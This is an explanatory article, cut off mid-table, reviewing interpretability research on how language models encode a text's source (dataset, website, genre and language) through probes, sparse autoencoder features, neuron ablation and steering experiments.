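# How language models encode where their training text came from

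## What does it mean for a model to encode where a text came from?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train these models on text from many places, including encyclopedias, newspapers, web forums, novels and code repositories, in dozens of languages. A text's source means its website, dataset, publisher, type of author, genre or original language. Training documents usually carry no source labels, but researchers can recover much of this information from inside a trained model. Provenance encoding is the information about a text's source that a model holds in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards).

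Some interpretability researchers look inside models for information about where a text came from. Other researchers study how the sources of training data shape the characters, values and trust judgments that models express. These two subjects are easy to confuse. If a classifier can identify Wikipedia passages from a model's activations, the model's predictions still may not depend on the information the classifier uses. The result also doesn't show whether training on Wikipedia gave the model any of its opinions.

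### Why the source helps with prediction

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest phase of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as learning to predict what comes next, given the opening of a document such as a book, a news article or a forum conversation. At each position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training mixes documents from all the sources together, and one set of weights has to predict them all.

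Different sources continue in different ways. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, take the example of wiki biographies, which tend to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. In a forum thread, the same name might lead into a joke or a complaint. Xie and colleagues modelled each document as the product of a hidden "concept" that shapes the whole of it, so that a good predictor has to infer the concept from the words so far. With the source in the role of the hidden concept, the prediction is:

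p(next | text) = Σ_s p(s | text) · p(next | text, s)

Here "text" is the passage so far, "next" is a candidate for the next token, and s is a possible source. The term p(s | text) is the probability that the passage comes from s, given its words, and p(next | text, s) is the probability of the candidate if the passage does come from s. The sign Σ_s means that the products of these two probabilities are summed over all possible sources. The prediction is therefore an average of the candidate's probability under each source, with more weight on the likelier sources.

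An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. An encyclopedia supplies 20% of the training documents and a forum the other 80%. A document opens with a phrase that is common in the encyclopedia and rare in the forum.

| | Encyclopedia | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the phrase | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Share × probability | 0.006 | 0.0016 |
| Probability of the source after the phrase | 0.79 | 0.21 |
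| Probability of a certain next word | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The fourth row follows from the third by Bayes' rule. A single phrase raises the probability of "encyclopedia" from 20% to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0016), or about 79%. A predictor that ignored the phrase as evidence about the source would give the next word a probability of 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12. With the updated weights, the probability is 0.79 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 0.05, or about 0.33. If the word does come next, the penalty falls from 2.12 to 1.12 (in natural logarithms). About one time in five, the document will be a forum post and the updated weights may increase the penalty, but on average they reduce it. A second phrase that was equally strong evidence, and independent of the first within each source, would raise the probability of "encyclopedia" to 98%.

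### A useful quantity need not be a stored one

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so a network that fits the training mixture well will output something near 0.33 in the example, whatever it computes internally. It might compute a quantity that tracks whether the text comes from an encyclopedia or a forum, or it might rely on many separate associations between particular phrases and next words, with no internal quantity that a researcher would call the source. Xie and colleagues' proofs don't show which of these a real model does. They assumed a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and they drew their documents from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. Researchers still use sums of this kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses one over hidden tasks and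 the cues that point to them, and presents it as a conceptual abstraction.

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) gives a better argument for expecting a model to encode the source. The last layers of a network compute the prediction from an intermediate vector, so this vector must contain whatever in the preceding text bears on the next token. When all the observations come independently from the same generator, one of several possible, the vector needs to contain only the probability of each generator given the data. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on points scattered inside one of 784 possible rectangles. In the easier version of the task, a simple classifier on the final vector identified the right rectangle 87% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50.

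The assumption of independence does not hold for ordinary text. Even when the source is certain, the next word depends heavily on the words just before it, so the probabilities of the sources can be only part of what the vector represents. The argument also does not determine how the vector represents them.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea steered a teacher model's activations along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote ordinary prose, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A student model of 110 million parameters then trained from scratch on the prose alone. A linear classifier identified the active direction from the student's activations 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the teacher's probabilities and about 12.5% for chance. So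 a transformer can pick up a faint hidden variable planted in natural-looking text. A control student trained on unsteered prose also beat chance, probably because the eight directions occur in ordinary language anyway. In source research too, a classifier can succeed on a model that never had the training experience under study.

A model may encode a text's source in several separate parts of its activation space. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that five hidden processes produced jointly. The networks tracked each process in its own part of the activation space, using about 10 dimensions in total, whereas a full joint description would vary in 242. Early in training, they did this even when the processes depended on one another and the separation made predictions worse. If the same holds for web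 text, models may represent language, genre and publisher separately, and these representations together may only approximate the probabilities in the formula.

### The text, the fact and the name

The word "source" can refer to three things in a single exchange with a model. Suppose a user pastes in a forum post that cites an encyclopedia for a mountain's height, and asks whether the figure is right. The pasted text comes from a forum, and the source it cites is an encyclopedia. The model may have learned the height in training from somewhere else, such as a travel blog.

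Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. For the text in front of the model, the clues are in the words, and the formula explains why a predictor gains by using them. For the learned fact, the user's question need not contain any trace of the blog. A model could name the blog only if its weights stored that link along with the height, or if it made a good guess from general knowledge of where such facts appear. Pretraining gives a weaker reason to store the link, since it helps only with later text that depends on it. A name in a prompt is a different sort of thing again. It is a piece of text, it may be false, and the model can respond to the name "encyclopedia" without any ability to recognise encyclopedic prose. (Developers sometimes write such names into the training documents themselves, as labels.)

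### Finding a source in the activations

A claim that a model "encodes" a text's source may mean that the source can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model uses information about the source, or that the model can report the source, and each meaning needs its own kind of test.

All the tests begin with the model's activations, which are its internal states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a model splits its input into tokens and computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token position at each of several dozen layers. The state at one position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the last position after the final layer.

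A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from these vectors. To probe for source, a researcher collects passages of known origin, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and saves each passage's vector h from one layer. The probe learns a list of weights w_s and a constant b_s for each source, scores each source as w_s · h + b_s, and picks the one with the highest score. Its accuracy on new passages measures how decodable the source is.

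A probe's high score means little without a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the standard ones. One is to run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, since even random networks preserve a surprising amount of information about their input. Another is to shuffle the labels, so that the probe can succeed only by memorising, and subtract that score from the real one. Belinkov notes that shuffled labels suit properties of single words and that their use for whole sentences is less clear, so they are an awkward fit for source, which is a property of whole passages. A comparison with a classifier that sees only the words matters more here. In Laubrock's study of human and AI authorship, simple counts of word sequences also separated the two kinds of text well. Where that happens, the probe shows that the model preserves clues to the source, but it is much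 weaker evidence that the model derives anything about the source from them.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) also points out that probes in general can pick up properties correlated with the one they are meant to detect. If all the encyclopedia passages describe towns and all the forum passages discuss phones, a probe trained to detect source may be detecting topic instead.

A probe can find only what the researcher has labels for, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), it computes feature strengths z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and then rebuilds the vector as zW_dec + b_dec. The function σ keeps most entries of z at zero, so each feature is active on few texts. W_enc and W_dec are tables of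 learned weights, and each row of W_dec is the direction for one feature. Researchers usually name a feature after the passages that activate it most, so a feature whose top passages all come from legal contracts would be called the "contract" feature.

Liu and Deng object that such names rest on correlation and leave open what the feature does in the computation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report another problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model with a tenth of the pretraining computation. A dictionary also depends on the texts used to build it, so failing to find a "forum" feature does not show that the model lacks the information.

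### Does the model use it?

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can decode, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Ablation removes a feature or direction from the activations. Ablating a sparse autoencoder feature means setting its strength to zero, which subtracts its contribution from the activation vector. Steering adds a direction to the activations, often scaled up, to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way. A test for source might ablate an "encyclopedia" direction and check whether the model's predictions get worse on encyclopedia text but stay the same on other text.

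Steering experiments need a comparison with a random direction of equal size, because any large enough disturbance will have some effect. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* for facts such as which country a city belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the extracted directions switched the preferred answer to the intended one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions. The study also shows that directions can be good for decoding a category but poor for steering the model. In Qwen3 14B, the directions extracted for the classification of animals and other organisms identified the right category 80% of the time, but steering along them succeeded only 12% of the time.

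Interventions can also mislead. A strong push can produce activations unlike any the model computes in normal operation, and the response is then weak evidence about ordinary use. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, add that the whole approach relies on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to straight directions in activation space. Where that fails, changing one attribute may alter others, so pushing along a "forum" direction might also increase informality or bad spelling. Null results are hard to interpret too, because a failed intervention may mean that the model ignores the information or that it keeps a second copy. Jerpelea found that later layers could also undo steering at a single layer, and therefore steered at many layers at once.

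### Can the model say so?

Readout is the step by which represented information reaches the model's answer, and it can fail. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with the model's own answers for a different property, the capabilities that a query calls for, in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. In 29.6% of 920 queries, the probes got all three labels right and the model's answer did not. The opposite happened in 3.6%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on one task, where a probe recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong.

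Laubrock found a wide gap between what models encode about authorship and what they report. Probes separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked the strongest current models to name the human or AI author of a text and found that they needed only one text to do so, which suggests that at least some models can report a source.

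A correct answer also doesn't show that the model has consulted its own provenance encoding. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their internal states, and found that the right label could often be predicted from the input text alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a description to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state, so that it would change if the state did. If a model correctly names a forum because it spots a username in the passage, its answer reveals little about its activations.

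### Base models, assistants and personas

Results also depend on which stage of a model researchers test. A base model has only been through pretraining, and it continues text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by adjusting its weights on dialogues so that its replies better match what the developer wants. According to Marks and colleagues, sparse autoencoders built on a base model usually still work on the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training leaves many of the model's internal features in place. The model's answers are less stable. Post-training made answers in Laubrock's authorship task less sensitive on average, and it corrected several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. A provenance feature in a base model may therefore remain after post-training, while the model gets better or worse at reporting it.

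A persona is a character, with traits and beliefs, that a model can simulate when it produces text. To predict a forum thread well, a model has to represent something of the participants' goals and ways of writing, so inferring the source also narrows down who might be speaking. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines one such character, the assistant, which makes it plausible that the mix of sources in pretraining affects how assistants behave. Probing or ablating a single finished model cannot establish this effect. Researchers have to train models that differ in their sources and in as little else as possible, then compare how they behave.

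## Can a text's dataset, website or genre be read from inside the model?

A model can infer a text's source only if the text contains some sign of it. Many of these signs are obvious, such as those that distinguish Python code from an encyclopedia article. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to sort passages from six sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia and the scientific repository arXiv. It classified 98.25% of them correctly.

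### Fingerprints in training datasets

Mansour and Heckel compared seven datasets that ought to look alike: C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, DolmaCC, RedPajama-V2, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. All seven come from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages published by a nonprofit, and their developers processed it in broadly similar ways. They extracted the text from each page, discarded pages that failed simple rules (very short ones, for example) and removed duplicates. Some also kept only the pages that another model rated highly. A dataset's fingerprint is any statistical regularity that lets a classifier recognise its passages.

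Their classifier began as an ordinary language model with 160 million parameters. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score for each dataset, then trained it on 160 million tokens from each. On new passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which went through the most similar processing, it was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. With five datasets to choose from, it was right 60.7% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two machine learning researchers who studied samples from C4 and FineWeb and then sorted 100 unlabelled passages averaged 63% accuracy. The classifier reached about 87% on the same two datasets.

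Some fingerprints are easy to explain. The software that extracted the text for DCLM-Baseline often put blank lines between sentences, and FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of educational and scientific pages. C4 and FineWeb differ less visibly, so Mansour and Heckel altered the passages in several ways, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the rewriting, and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb passages | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
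|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, with the layout kept | 83.2% |
| Rewritten freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with formatting discouraged | 66.0% |
| Original words, with formatting stripped out | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Removing the layout lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, but wording and content also help identify a text's dataset. These marks reflect how a dataset's makers cleaned their pages more than who published them, so the same web page could appear in both C4 and FineWeb with different marks in each.

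Differences of this kind affect how well a model predicts text. Mansour and Heckel trained a separate small model on each of the seven datasets, and another on an equal mixture of the seven with the same total number of tokens. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so lower is better. On DCLM-Baseline text, the model trained on C4 scored 54.8 and the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 32.3. The mixture model scored 33.4, although only a seventh of its training text came from DCLM-Baseline. On each of the seven datasets, only the model trained on that dataset alone scored better than the mixture model. The mixture model would perform this way if it identified which dataset a passage came from and adjusted its predictions. Mansour and Heckel did not look inside the model to see whether it did, and much of what it learned from the other six datasets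 would have helped even if it did not.

### Fingerprints in generated text

Models reproduce these fingerprints when they write. Mansour and Heckel tested three base models, each trained on a different one of the seven datasets: Falcon-7B (RefinedWeb), DCLM-7B (DCLM-Baseline) and a 1.8-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face (FineWeb-Edu). They gave each model a single token, drawn from those that begin passages in its training data, and let it continue. A classifier trained only on the original datasets assigned 89.15% of the generated passages to the right dataset, close to its 89.76% accuracy on real passages.

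Two of these three datasets have unusually distinctive features, blank lines in one and educational content in the other, so the test was easier than telling C4 from FineWeb would have been. Each model was also trained on only one dataset, so it could learn that dataset's patterns without representing the dataset as one of several possible sources.

A second experiment used models with mixed training data. SlimPajama is a collection with seven labelled sources, and its makers had released one model trained on all seven and another trained on only four: books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Mansour and Heckel prompted each model with random tokens and used a classifier to sort the output by source. The shares roughly matched the known training proportions. The classifier labelled almost none of the four-source model's output as arXiv or Stack Exchange, which that model had not trained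 on, though it mistook some Common Crawl text for C4, which is itself a subset of Common Crawl. These models can evidently imitate several sources at about the right rates. They may not need an internal record of the source to do this, because the earlier words in a passage already contain signs of its source and the model can use them at every step.

Post-training data can also leave detectable traces in a model's output. Assistants respond to a single token with a greeting, so Mansour and Heckel used prompts from OpenHermes-2.5, a public collection of instructions. Their classifier could tell most pairs of assistants apart, but its error rate on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 was 48.7%, no better than guessing. A much stronger classifier still got 30% wrong. The two assistants were far easier to distinguish on prompts from two other collections, so Mansour and Heckel suggested that DeepSeek-V3's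 post-training data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such training could have this effect, they trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 of the prompts. Accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%, which makes their explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### Single neurons for a data subset

The classifiers in these experiments were trained specifically to recognise datasets, so they show that the clues exist, but an ordinary language model might not use them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the information in models trained only to predict text. They used seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All were trained on the Pile, a public collection that records which subset each document belongs to. The team probed for nine subsets: Wikipedia, GitHub,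 Stack Exchange, the forum Hacker News, arXiv, abstracts from the medical database PubMed, American legal documents, US patents and emails from the company Enron.

Their method, sparse probing, limits how much of the model a probe can use. A neuron here is one unit in a model's feed-forward layers, and its activation at each token is a single number. For each document, Gurnee and colleagues took a random stretch of up to 512 tokens and averaged every neuron's activation over it. The probe then computes

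score = b + Σ_{i∈S} w_i · a_i

where a_i is the average activation of neuron i, w_i is its learned weight, b is a constant, and S is a set of at most k neurons. A high score means "this passage comes from the subset". With k = 1, the probe has to find a single neuron that does the job. A very simple way of choosing neurons, by the difference between their mean activation inside and outside the subset, worked about as well as far more expensive methods.

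Single neurons identified features of a text surprisingly well. Gurnee and colleagues show one that activates on US patent documents and hardly at all on other text, and they found more such neurons in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They measured performance by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a probe misses true cases or raises false alarms. Across all the features in the study, which also covered grammar, programming languages and facts about people, the best single neuron averaged about 0.83 and the best eight about 0.90. A random neuron averaged 0.57, and eight random ones 0.76. A good deal of the information is therefore spread thinly across the network, even when one neuron tracks a property closely.

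Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but not every feature followed this trend. Some properties of a passage's context had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Other features may split as models grow. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for all text in capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

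They also tested whether the models use these neurons, by ablating one throughout a passage and measuring the change in the prediction penalty. Predictions got worse in the neuron's own context and barely changed elsewhere. They report the size of the effect for a French neuron, whose removal raised the penalty on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, and presumably has other ways of tracking the context.

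This is good evidence that small models use some neurons that correspond closely to a data subset. It is much less certain that the patent neuron detects patents specifically. The same study found a neuron that identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of all its activations, and most of the rest were section headings. The patent neuron might similarly respond to a style of technical and legal drafting that also occurs outside patents.

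### Do models route text by source?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If experts specialised by source, researchers could see this in the router's choices without training a probe, and they would also know that the distinction affected the computation.

The results conflict. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that the experts in its own model specialise in particular kinds of data, while those in Mixtral-8x7B receive tokens from every domain at close to uniform rates. In *ReMoE* (2024), one expert in one layer received more than half of all tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange. All three sites contain a lot of code and mathematical markup, so that expert may well specialise in formal notation, wherever it comes from.

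*RouterInterp* (2026), a more recent study, found evidence against routing by source. It traced about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile, and most experts received tokens from a given subset at or below the rate for the corpus as a whole. The study proposes that each expert handles a scattered collection of very small domains, which occur in roughly equal proportion across the subsets. The model's activations could still encode the source even if the router sorts tokens by something else.

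### Genre probes

A single website can carry several genres, such as a newspaper's reports, opinion pieces and instructions. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) used probes to look for genre in Mistral-7B's activations, averaged over each text. One dataset contained texts that a version of Mistral-7B wrote from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo divided these into chunks and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. The other dataset was CORE, a collection of English web pages, with its labels merged into eight categories such as news report, sports report, opinion and personal blog.

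The best probe reached an F1 of 0.98 on the five machine-written genres and 0.71 on the eight kinds of web page. Accuracy rose towards the later layers. The lower score is more informative, because almost any method can tell code from speech, whereas opinion pieces and personal blogs overlap. The machine-written dataset can also inflate scores, because several chunks can come from the same text. Unless the split between training and test data keeps those chunks together, a probe can score higher by having trained on other parts of a text it is tested on.

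Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues found that their probes scored better on the trained model than on a copy with random weights. They took this to rule out spurious correlations, but it shows only that training made the activations more useful for telling genres apart. A trained model also represents topics far better than a random one does. Since sports reports are about sport, a probe that detects only the topic would also score better on the trained model.

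### Features for machine-written text

The two most relevant studies of sparse autoencoder features are about machine-written text. Both used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders trained on its activations.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, added up each feature's activations over a text and looked for features that separated human from machine writing. To check these features, they measured accuracy separately for each domain and text generator, read the passages with the strongest activations, and steered the model along a feature's direction to see how its writing changed. Some features worked across many domains, including feature 3608, which corresponded to excessive complexity, and feature 8264, which corresponded to repetition.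 Others were specific to one domain. Two features that detect particular families of generators were very sensitive to sentence length.

Kuznetsov and colleagues list feature 4560 under "Reddit" and feature 4773 under "Wikipedia". These features help to pick out machine-written text among Reddit posts and Wikipedia-style text respectively, but neither is a feature for the website itself. Kuznetsov and colleagues interpret feature 4560 as marking speculative connections, while feature 4773 seems to mark invented facts. A feature's label can also depend on the method used to interpret it. A public catalogue linked feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to words about diabetes, whereas Kuznetsov and colleagues associate them with complexity and assertive claims.

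In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested feature names more strictly. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from sample passages, then predicted from the description alone how strongly the feature would activate on other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual strength. Some versions of the detector kept only features whose descriptions scored above a threshold, such as 0.7.

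A simple linear classifier on the unmodified model's activations detected machine-written text well. On a separate test set, it scored a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one 94% of the time. A comparable classifier on more than 930 stylistic properties, such as punctuation, function words and grammar, did so 78% of the time. The activations therefore contain usable information that these properties do not supply. On a collection of academic peer reviews, both classifiers were almost perfect, so the activations had no measurable advantage.

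The features behind these results seem to track formatting and boilerplate more than machine authorship itself. On the general collection, the most important features from the unmodified model responded to HTML attributes and software licence boilerplate. These are the closest either study comes to features for site format. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the detector used a text's domain as a shortcut. They also trained a version of the model for detection, and on the peer reviews one of its features responded to double colons after bold headings. This pattern appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o.

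The descriptions were tested by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, then comparing the effect on the detector with the feature's estimated importance. For the unmodified model's features, the rank correlation between the two was around 0.4 on the general collection and around 0.8 on the peer reviews. This tests what the detector depends on, but doesn't show whether Gemma uses the same features to predict the next token.

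### Separating the source from its topic and layout

In nearly all of these studies, a probe for a text's source may be detecting its topic instead. Patents and Enron emails also differ in vocabulary, layout and typical sentence length, and the model may not represent the source beyond these features.

The clues are still evidence about the source, and a model that inferred the source would have to start from them. The test is whether it combines them into something that changes its other predictions. For example, a model with a general representation of Wikipedia should predict Wikipedia's layout after a passage that has only Wikipedia's wording. The direction a probe finds should respond to either clue alone, and steering along it should make both more likely. The best controls come close to testing for this.

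The easiest control is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words, but Mansour and Heckel's results suggest that this isn't enough by itself. Word counts separated C4 from FineWeb with 63.5% accuracy, so a probe that reached 80% would look impressive, but it might only be detecting line breaks. A fair baseline for source also has to include layout.

Matching topics is harder because it requires the same content in different forms. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) expressed medical facts in four registers, including that of a textbook, to test whether probes for correct answers still worked when the register changed. A register is the combination of vocabulary, syntax and abbreviation that suits a given audience or channel. Researchers could use the same design to train a probe to identify the register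 while keeping the facts fixed.

For genre, a researcher can also train a probe on some websites and test it on others. If a "forum" probe works on a forum that supplied none of its training passages, it has probably learned more than the layout of one site. A probe for a single website can't be tested on other sites in this way, but the researcher can hold out topics, authors or years instead. Laubrock applied the same principle to probing for human and AI authorship, holding out whole groups of texts that shared a source in each of ten rounds of testing. Laubrock also repeated the procedure with labels shuffled within those groups. This control can't show whether a probe relies on topic, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and topic.

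Causal intervention is the only control that tests whether the model uses information about a text's source. It works best alongside the other controls, because ablating a direction that encodes only the topic of sports would also make predictions worse on sports reports.

| Study | Property | Surface baseline | Test on other collections | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pile subset | None, but a comparison with random neurons | No | Ablation of single neurons, with worse prediction in the matching context |
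| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues | Genre | None, but a comparison with a random-weights model | No | None |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Machine-written text | A check for sensitivity to shallow properties such as sentence length | Yes | Steering, to interpret features |
| Dugan and colleagues | Machine-written text | More than 930 stylistic properties | Yes | Rewriting of the text to remove one property at a time |

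Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues matched topics across their categories. The peer reviews in Dugan and colleagues' study come closer to matching topics because the collection pairs human reviews with machine-written ones, but on those reviews the surface baseline did as well as the activations. No study in the table combines matched topics, a full surface baseline and an intervention on the language model itself.

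### How much evidence is there for particular websites?

There is very little evidence that models encode which website a text came from. The best comes from Gurnee and colleagues, whose Pile subsets include Wikipedia, GitHub, Hacker News and arXiv, each a single website or close to it. Probes could identify these subsets, but each site has its own subject matter and layout, so the probes may have detected those instead. The detailed ablation example concerns patents, not any of these sites. None of the sparse autoencoder studies above identifies a feature for a particular website. Such features may well exist, since a dictionary can hold millions of entries and researchers have looked closely at only a small number.

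Experiments with artificial languages suggest that models can learn to represent a text's source without labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on documents generated from formal grammars, without telling them which rules had produced each document. Linear probes could still identify the rules from the activations, even after short prompts. *Beyond URLs* (2025) probed models trained on natural text, which is much messier, for authorship, topic and quality. Accuracy was lowest in the model with standard pretraining. Models that had also seen each page's web address during training did better on authorship and quality, so standard pretraining seems to leave some source-related information less accessible than it could be.

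The most useful experiment not yet done would compare websites of the same genre. Two newspapers often cover the same event, and two technical forums often discuss the same software. A researcher could match such passages by topic, remove the layout and site names, and test whether a probe on the model's activations still identifies the website more accurately than a classifier given only the words. If so, ablating the direction the probe found should make the model's predictions worse for one newspaper and leave them almost unchanged for the other.

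## How do models represent the language a text comes from?

Researchers have traced language further inside models than any other part of a text's source. But the phrase "the language a text comes from" is ambiguous. If a Madrid newspaper publishes a Spanish translation of a German report about a rail accident, the text's language is Spanish and its original language is German. A model that answers questions about the accident may have learned about it from an English website, without being trained on either version.

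The language a text is written in helps far more with prediction than the language it was translated from. When an article has been translated from German into Spanish, a model has to track that it is in Spanish, or it will get almost every word wrong. The German original changes the odds of only some words and phrases.

### Neurons and features for a language

*Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a search method that several later studies adopted. The first step is to run texts in several languages through a model and record how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each language. Dividing these frequencies by their sum gives a share p_k for each language k, and the neuron's score is the entropy of the shares:

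LAPE = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. A neuron that is active on half of all French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of four other languages scores 0.37. The score is 1.61 for a neuron that is equally active in all five languages. The neurons with the lowest scores count as language-specific if they are active often enough in at least one language. A neuron that responds to two languages can also score low, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) mapped such overlaps in Llama 3.1.

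A neuron may also serve several unrelated purposes, so Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for sparse autoencoder features. They compared the same sentences in ten languages. For each feature and language, they subtracted the feature's mean activation in the other nine languages from its mean activation in that language. They treated the features with the largest differences as candidates for language-specific features. Because the sentences have the same content in every language, topic cannot explain these differences, whereas it might explain a website probe's results.

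Such a feature might still detect only Spanish words or Chinese characters. One 2026 paper is even titled *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. Deng and colleagues tested a version of this possibility by replacing the final noun of sentences with its equivalent in another language. French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish features more after a Spanish opening than they did alone, and activated their own languages' features less. Both effects grew in deeper layers and were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The features therefore respond to context as well as to the word.

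Ablation showed that the models use these features. Removing the top two features for a language worsened predictions on text in that language far more than on other text. In some layers, removing both French features together worsened predictions on French text by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. It also worsened predictions on Spanish text in several layers, because the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

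### The layers where language matters

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) measured how similar a model's activations were for sentences that were translations of each other and for unrelated sentences. Translations had more similar activations, and the difference was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, where a model takes in and produces a particular language.

The middle layers may lean towards English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used a method called the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to its intermediate layers, on French, German, Dutch and Mandarin text. For words that carry much of the meaning, the representations were close to English first and moved to the right language later. Deng and colleagues object that the logit lens is often badly wrong except in the last few layers, and *Lingua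 Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) raises a similar doubt in its title. But Schut and colleagues also found that steering vectors worked better when computed from English text, and this evidence doesn't depend on the logit lens.

The language of a text has a large effect on a model's representations, even if the middle layers share much of the meaning across languages. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared sentences in 18 languages and found that, 36.2% of the time, a sentence's representation was closer to that of a sentence with different content in the same language than to that of its own translation. However, models process language and meaning partly in separate components. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found that some attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, handled the choice of target language, while others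 handled the meaning of the sentence. Steering 1% of the relevant heads made models translate about as well without an instruction as with one.

### Switching the output language

The simplest steering experiment changes one feature in one layer. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the features whose activations differed most between 1,000 English sentences and their translations. They then ran 500 English prompts through Gemma 2 9B while raising one feature's activation by the average difference. For comparison, they asked the instruction-trained version of the model to write in the target language. A classifier identified the language of each output, and a second model scored how closely the output matched the prompt in meaning. Outputs in the wrong language scored zero for meaning.

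| Target language | Right language, steered | Right language, prompted | Meaning score, steered | Meaning score, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 |

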